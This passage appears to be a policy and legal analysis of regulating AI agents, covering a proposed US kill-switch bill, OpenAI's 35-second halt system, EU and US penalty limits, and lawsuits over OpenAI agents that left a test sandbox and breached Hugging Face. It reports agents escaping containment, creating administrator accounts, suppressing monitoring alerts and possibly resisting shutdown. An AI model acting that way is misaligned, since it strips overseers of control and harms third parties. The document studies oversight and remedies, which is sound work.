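The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would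 have to tell users how it affects them. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, which would protect the evidence.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, each day's maximum penalty would equal about two weeks' revenue from the system. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

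Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argue that no law now guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful models. They also expect developers with reliable controls to win customers in riskier markets. The first argument is strong for the United States, where the market access rule protects share prices but no comparable federal rule covers general-purpose models.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the main practical objection that a shutdown could interrupt businesses that rely on the model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider other options when writing the detailed rules, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but does not have to adopt any of the gentler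 measures.

Semafor doubts that a switch would be easy to implement, because advanced models may resist shutdown. This is a reason to put the switch outside the agent's control and test it regularly, not to go without one. IDC objects that the government's power would rest on an undefined standard and that the penalties would burden smaller vendors more. But the text defines covered incidents, and few small vendors earn $500 million from one AI system. A fairer criticism is that some definitions are too broad. Almost any odd behaviour by an agent could count as pursuing an unintended goal, which would leave much to the Secretary's judgement.

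The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, while the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The government could argue that the test exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the model would still have been unreleased. The bill would not help the 1,800 applicants either, because their vendor is probably too small to be covered and the agent pursued the goal the employer had given it.

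The bill also sets no specific time limit within which a company must be able to stop its system, though the Secretary could add one in the detailed rules.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The Chinese news site Ifeng explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A job needs permission each time it asks the model for more output, and a stop order withdraws that permission. The delay occurs because OpenAI's servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests until it works again.

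This would be much faster than the response Stan (2026) reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. But the 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitoring program has decided to intervene, so the full delay also includes the time needed to notice the problem and make that decision. If the recruitment employer had a 15-minute check and a 35-second halt, the check would account for nine wrongful rejections and the halt for about a third of one. An authority should therefore ask a company for the full delay, measured in a drill, and not just the time its switch takes.

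Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the agent. The recruitment agent would take about 23 actions in that time, or roughly two applications. Knight's router would have made about 52,000 trades.

The figure is OpenAI's own standard, and no law requires it. It applies only to research. OpenAI has separate arrangements for its public services, so a vendor that builds on an OpenAI model could not promise its customers the same speed. The Federal Trade Commission could still pursue OpenAI for deception if the published figure proved false.

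### What remains after the agent stops

Stopping an agent does not stop the work it has given to other agents. If the vendor halted the recruitment agent at noon on Saturday, the assessment agent could keep evaluating answers it had already received. The A2A protocol lets one agent ask another to cancel a task, but the other agent may reply that it cannot. Short-lived permissions are a useful backup. The recruiter's delegation token in the earlier example was valid until Sunday evening. If it had lasted only 15 minutes, and the vendor's software had renewed it only while the agent was running, other companies' systems would have started refusing the agent's requests soon after the halt.

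Agents can also leave things behind in other systems, such as the administrator accounts that OpenAI's staff had to remove. A company that stops an agent should therefore use its log to list every account, file and scheduled task the agent created, and tell the owners of any outside systems involved.

Completed actions are harder to deal with. The employer can change a rejection back in its own database, but it cannot unsend an email, and the applicant may have accepted another job by Monday. A delay before irreversible steps would help more here than a faster switch, since applicants rejected on a Saturday night don't need to know before Monday. If the vendor's software had held all rejection emails until a recruiter checked the weekend's totals, the employer could have corrected all 1,800 decisions before any applicant heard of them. Delay is less practical for an agent that blocks fraudulent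 payments, because a payment could go through during a two-day wait.

Switching an agent off can also hurt people. Pausing a recruitment agent for a weekend does little more than create a backlog of applications, but if a city used an agent to approve emergency housing payments, stopping it abruptly on a Friday evening could leave families without a place to sleep. The city would need staff who could take over, or a simpler program that continued the payments already approved. It could safely switch the agent to another model only if it had tested the agent with that model beforehand.

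For this reason, a good stopping procedure has more than one setting. The recruitment agent could keep collecting applications and forwarding strong candidates while the vendor blocked only its rejections. The housing agent could keep making payments but lose the power to refuse anyone. Knight's engineers increased the firm's losses by improvising a repair while the system was running, so a company should choose these settings in advance, practise using them and name the person who may turn the agent back on.

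## Choosing a penalty or another remedy

Once an authority has established that a company broke the law, it has to decide what the company must pay and change. It has little precedent to follow. By 6 December 2026, no authority was known to have fined a company for something an AI agent did, although California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The legal limits on penalties are clearer than the amounts authorities will choose.

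### The maximum fines

National authorities impose fines under Article 99 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* and Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. Only the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, under Article 101. Where the table gives both a sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover, the higher figure normally applies.

| Legal basis | Breach | Maximum | Who pays |
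|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99(3) | Banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | €35 million or 7% | Any company that breaks the ban |
| AI Act, Article 99(4) | Duties for high-risk systems, including logs, and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors |
| AI Act, Article 99(5) | Misleading answers to national authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% | Whoever gave the answer |
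| AI Act, Article 101 | Duties for general-purpose models; refusing information or access | €15 million or 3% | Providers of those models |
| GDPR, Article 83(5) | Basic principles and people's rights, including those on automated decisions | €20 million or 4% | Organisations that control or process the data |
| GDPR, Article 83(4) | Security, record-keeping and breach notification | €10 million or 2% | The same |
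| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Unfair treatment of consumers | £300,000 or 10% | Businesses that deal with consumers |
| California, SB 53 | Failing to publish, report or follow the company's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Large developers of the most powerful models |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same |

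If the employer in the recruitment case has a turnover of €2 billion, the most it could pay for failing to oversee the agent is €60 million, because that is 3% of its turnover and more than €15 million. The GDPR maximum for unlawful automated decisions would be €80 million. British consumer law hardly applies to recruitment, but it would permit a penalty of £200 million for a shop with a £2 billion turnover whose agent obstructed refunds.

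For small companies, Article 99 caps fines at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. Where those are €15 million and 3%, a small vendor with a turnover of €40 million could pay at most €1.2 million. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the 2026 amendments extended this lower cap to "small mid-cap" companies, the next size up. A vendor of that size with a turnover of €150 million now faces a maximum of €4.5 million instead of €15 million.

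Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a laboratory that refuses a request for information, answers it misleadingly or denies access to a model faces the same maximum fine as for any other breach by a model's provider, not the 1% limit for misleading answers. For a laboratory with a turnover of €20 billion, that maximum would be €600 million. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that the Commission uses the turnover of the whole group, so a laboratory could not reduce the fine by placing its model in a small subsidiary.

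The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. OpenAI's decision to continue its test after the alert of 27 June would be evidence of negligence. But the agents left Hugging Face's systems on 13 July 2026, before Article 101 began to apply on 2 August, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place. A fine would be easier to defend for a failure that continued into August, or for a misleading answer to a later request.

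American limits are much lower. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to match California's more closely. Both states' laws cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 18 hours' revenue.

New York can also penalise a developer that fails to follow its own safety framework, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. The finding doesn't show that fear of penalties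 was the cause. Still, if lawmakers intend to punish companies for departing from their frameworks, they should set some minimum content for those frameworks.

### When the FTC can fine a company

The US Federal Trade Commission normally cannot fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to stop and seek a civil penalty if the company breaks the order, which usually lasts 20 years. Facebook agreed to such an order over privacy in 2012 without paying a fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken the order.

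The FTC can seek a penalty for a first offence if the company knowingly broke one of its specific rules, or a law for which Congress has provided penalties, such as the children's online privacy law. It can also do so if the company knew the FTC had already found the same practice unlawful in a contested case against somebody else. None of these routes obviously covers an agent that escapes from a test.

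Getting money back for victims has become harder too. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its usual route through the courts to recover consumers' losses. The remaining route is slower and generally requires the FTC to win an administrative case first.

Suppose the assessment company had falsely advertised that its staff tested every change to its agent. The FTC could order it to stop making that claim but probably could not fine it. If the company repeated the claim after the order, each violation could cost it about $53,000.

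### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

In the first lawsuit, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) asked a California court on 29 September 2026 for an injunction, an order that would restrict OpenAI's conduct. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

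LASST relies partly on California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also cites a state law, in force since January, that prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and it alleges that employees or officers either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it.

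OpenAI can point out that the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claim against Perplexity under the same computer crime law. But that ruling depended on a customer using Perplexity's assistant, whereas OpenAI ran its agents itself.

LASST also has to show that it lost money or property. It argues that it diverted work and resources to respond to the breach. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case about a doctors' association, so the nonprofit has a reasonable chance of having its case heard.

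California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable". It claims that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal theory states have also used against makers of lead paint and opioids. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from these practices.

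Bonta's suit uses the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance instead of SB 53, so it avoids the dispute over whether the breach was a "critical safety incident". But a court will have to decide whether a risk to everybody with an internet connection is a nuisance, and how to calculate the profits from a research test. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

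### One breach or 1,800?

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) gives the number of agents and actions in the complaint, and the total penalty would be very different depending on which of the two is counted as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for each defendant |
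|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted to the state | More than 80 | More than $200,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | About 700 | About $1.75 million |
| Each action in the attack | About 17,600 | About $44 million |

The complaint names two OpenAI organisations, so the last figure could double to $88 million. It also alleges about 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki, which would add $42.5 million for each defendant if every edit counted.

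Counting an agent's actions is a poor way to set a penalty, because the number depends on how the software divides its work. One agent might copy a folder of 500 files with a single command, while another might copy the files one by one, with the same result. Fining the second agent's company 500 times as much would encourage engineers to combine actions, which would make the log less detailed.

Counting victims is fairer. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted the people the sellers had approached rather than each false statement. Under that method, the attacks themselves would produce a small penalty, but the claim that OpenAI misled its users could produce a very large one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge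 had counted individual communications.

In Europe, by contrast, the breach is normally the company's failure to meet a duty, and Article 99 requires authorities to consider the number of people affected when setting the fine. The employer would therefore have committed one breach, by failing to oversee its agent, and the 1,800 rejections would make that breach more serious. Under the GDPR, the total fine for several breaches in the same or linked processing cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious one. An agent applying the same settings all weekend would probably count as the same or linked processing, so the employer's maximum fine would stay at €80 million.

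The AI Act and the GDPR could still lead to two fines for the same conduct over one weekend. In its 2022 *bpost* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice allowed two authorities to punish the same conduct under laws with different aims, provided that clear rules permitted this, the authorities coordinated and the total was proportionate. The market surveillance authority and the data protection authority should agree early which failures each will pursue.

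### When several companies are at fault

An authority can fine each company for the duty that company neglected, rather than divide one fine among them. The employer left the agent unsupervised, the vendor may have failed to plan for changes in outside services, and the assessment company, if the high-risk rules cover it, may have neglected a duty to test a change before releasing it.

Limits based on turnover can lead to a larger penalty for the company that is less to blame. Even if the vendor was mainly at fault, it would pay no more than €1.2 million, while the employer could pay up to €60 million for a smaller failure. The authority should first decide how serious each breach was, then adjust for the company's size. Otherwise it will be tempted to pursue the employer because the employer has more money.

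Compensation follows a different rule. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, an applicant can claim the full amount from any organisation responsible for the harm, which can then recover the others' shares. Suppose a court awarded €500 to each of the 1,800 applicants, a total of €900,000. The employer might pay everyone, then recover 50% from the vendor and 20% from the assessment company, and bear the remaining €270,000 itself. If the assessment company had gone bankrupt, the loss would fall on the other organisations, not on the applicants.

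American courts have not settled how far a vendor is liable for its customers' hiring decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant alleged that screening tools made by the software company Workday discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge let the main claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. The judge did not decide whether the tools had discriminated, but vendors can no longer assume that only employers will face such claims.

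### Orders, deletion, monitors and compensation

The most useful remedy for the 1,800 applicants would be an order requiring the employer to reopen their applications and have a recruiter consider them before it filled the remaining posts. This would give them back a chance of a job, which a fine would not. If those posts had already been filled, the applicants would need compensation.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In a 2023 settlement covering more than 200 applicants, the company paid $365,000, or at most about $1,800 each, and agreed to invite them to apply again. At the same rate, a settlement covering 1,800 people would come to about $3.3 million. The software followed a fixed rule, so fault was much easier to prove than it would be with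 an AI agent.

If the cause of the fault is known, an order to correct the vendor's product is usually better for the employer's other staff and applicants than an order to withdraw it. Withdrawal makes more sense if the vendor cannot explain the fault or show that its repair works. The authority could then allow the product back into use after a new test on, say, 3,000 applications.

An authority can also order a company to delete data or models. In 2023 the FTC alleged that a facial recognition system used by Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using such systems for five years and to delete the images it had collected, along with any models built from them. It also had to tell other companies that held the data to delete it.

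Deletion stops a company from benefiting from data it should not have had, but it would not suit every failure. Deleting the laboratory's model would not change the vendor's habit of accepting any evaluation it received. Deleting the agent's memories from the January weekend would be more useful, because those memories might influence its later decisions. The authority should keep a sealed copy of them first, because the applicants may need it as evidence.

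If an authority doubts that a company will change, it can require an outside monitor. Knight Capital's settlement with the SEC required an independent consultant to review its trading controls. A monitor for an AI agent could watch a shutdown drill, read a sample of logs every month and report directly to the authority. The company usually pays the monitor, so the authority should approve the appointment and be the only one able to end it.

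Courts can issue broader orders. In September 2026, Lotz reports, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Such an order would be very hard to supervise. The injunction LASST wants would add little, since it would largely require OpenAI to obey laws that already bind it. A judge could more easily enforce an order that banned live internet access during hacking tests and required an outsider to check the barrier before each test.

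### Missing records as a breach in themselves

American financial regulators have shown that an authority can punish a firm for failing to keep records without proving what the records contained or that any of them concerned fraud. Staff at large banks had discussed business on WhatsApp and in private text messages, which their employers did not keep. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million, and the bank paid the Commodity Futures Trading Commission another $75 million. By early 2025 the two agencies had imposed roughly $3 billion in penalties on more than 100 firms.

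The AI Act permits a similar approach. The vendor's and the employer's duties to store logs both fall under the 3% limit. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion that deleted its logs after two months could be fined up to €60 million, even if its agent had treated every applicant properly. The authority would need to prove only that the employer controlled the logs and did not keep them.

When evidence is missing, victims benefit more from a presumption in their favour. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

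Suppose an agent that organises a family's files deletes ten years of photographs. The family can show that the photographs were there before the agent ran and disappeared during its task. If the vendor withholds the log, the family no longer has to identify the fault in the software. The family still has to show that the defect caused the loss, but the court can presume that too if the damage is typical of such a defect.

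The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so a vendor that never made a log could say it had nothing to hand over. Under the directive, the court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The same applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The AI Act's logging duty may count as such a safety requirement for a high-risk system, but most agents that organise family files would not be high-risk.

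The rejected applicants cannot use the directive to claim for a job they didn't get. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have given people similar help in claims based on a company's fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The applicants would have to rely on the GDPR and equality law.

### How poor logs weaken deterrence

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in 1968. A company that considers only money compares what it gains from a breach with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the employer saves €100,000 a year by leaving its agent unsupervised, and there is a 10% chance of a fine, the fine has to exceed €1 million to deter it, or €10 million if the chance is 1%.

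Either figure would fit within the employer's €60 million limit, but not within the small vendor's limit of €1.2 million. Even the maximum fine could deter the vendor from saving €100,000 only if the chance of paying it was above about 8%.

The vendor designs the logs, which affect the authority's chance of proving a fault. Suppose the vendor's agent has a fault that would bring a fine of €1 million if the authority proved it.

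| | Good logs | Poor logs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of logging | €60,000 | None |
| Chance that the authority proves the fault | 20% | 2% |
| Expected fine for the fault | €200,000 | €20,000 |
| Total expected cost | €260,000 | €20,000 |

Poor logs save the vendor €240,000. Raising the fine for the fault to €1.2 million would increase that saving to €276,000, so the authority has to penalise the poor logs themselves. If it checked one vendor in five each year and always imposed the maximum fine for inadequate logs, the expected penalty would be €240,000, which would only just cancel the original saving. If it checked half of them, a fine above €480,000 would be enough.

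Checking logs is cheaper than proving a fault, so small authorities should spend a good part of their time on such checks.

Companies do not decide by this calculation alone. A vendor can lose customers after a public finding against it, and engineers may keep good records because they need them to repair the product. But a start-up with few assets may ignore a fine it could never pay. Compensation and bad publicity strengthen deterrence, but they also depend on someone being able to show what the agent did.

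### Whether penalties discourage disclosure

The same arithmetic supports a serious objection to heavy penalties. Companies that expect severe punishment may record less, search less and publish nothing.

California's case against OpenAI lends some support to this objection. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The figure of more than 80 losses of control also came from OpenAI. When KQED examined the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of frontier models that had publicly disclosed such failures. Bonta would have had much less evidence against a competitor that had the same problems but published nothing about them.

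But OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion only after Hugging Face had announced it. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, OpenAI withheld what an investigator most needed, and its selective disclosures are a weak argument for leniency.

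Lawmakers can protect companies that report problems without giving up penalties. German data protection law bars authorities from using a company's breach notification to fine it unless the company consents. Authorities can still use evidence from other sources, so the company has no reason to avoid reporting or to destroy its logs. The AI Act has a narrower protection for companies that test a product in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under an authority's supervision. Authorities may not fine these companies if they follow the agreed plan and the supervising authority's guidance in good faith, but the companies remain liable for damage to others.

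A US Senate bill from 2025, the RISE Act, went further. It would have shielded AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their products, provided the developers published specified technical information and kept it current. This would reward developers for publishing, but victims would lose some of their claims. The approach would also suit agents poorly, because they can harm people who never chose to use them.

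Leniency in fines is a better exchange, because victims lose nothing by it. In September 2024 the SEC found that Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank, had failed to keep staff messages, a breach for which other firms had paid millions. The SEC imposed no penalty because the bank had reported the problem itself, corrected it and cooperated.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has made this kind of treatment predictable. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the punitive part of the penalty. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. It also excludes violations found through monitoring that the law requires. An AI authority would have to drop that exclusion, because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them.

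The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. For the vendor with poor logs, that would be the €60,000 it should have spent on logging. The vendor would avoid the larger fine by coming forward but would not end up better off than a competitor that had kept proper records from the start.
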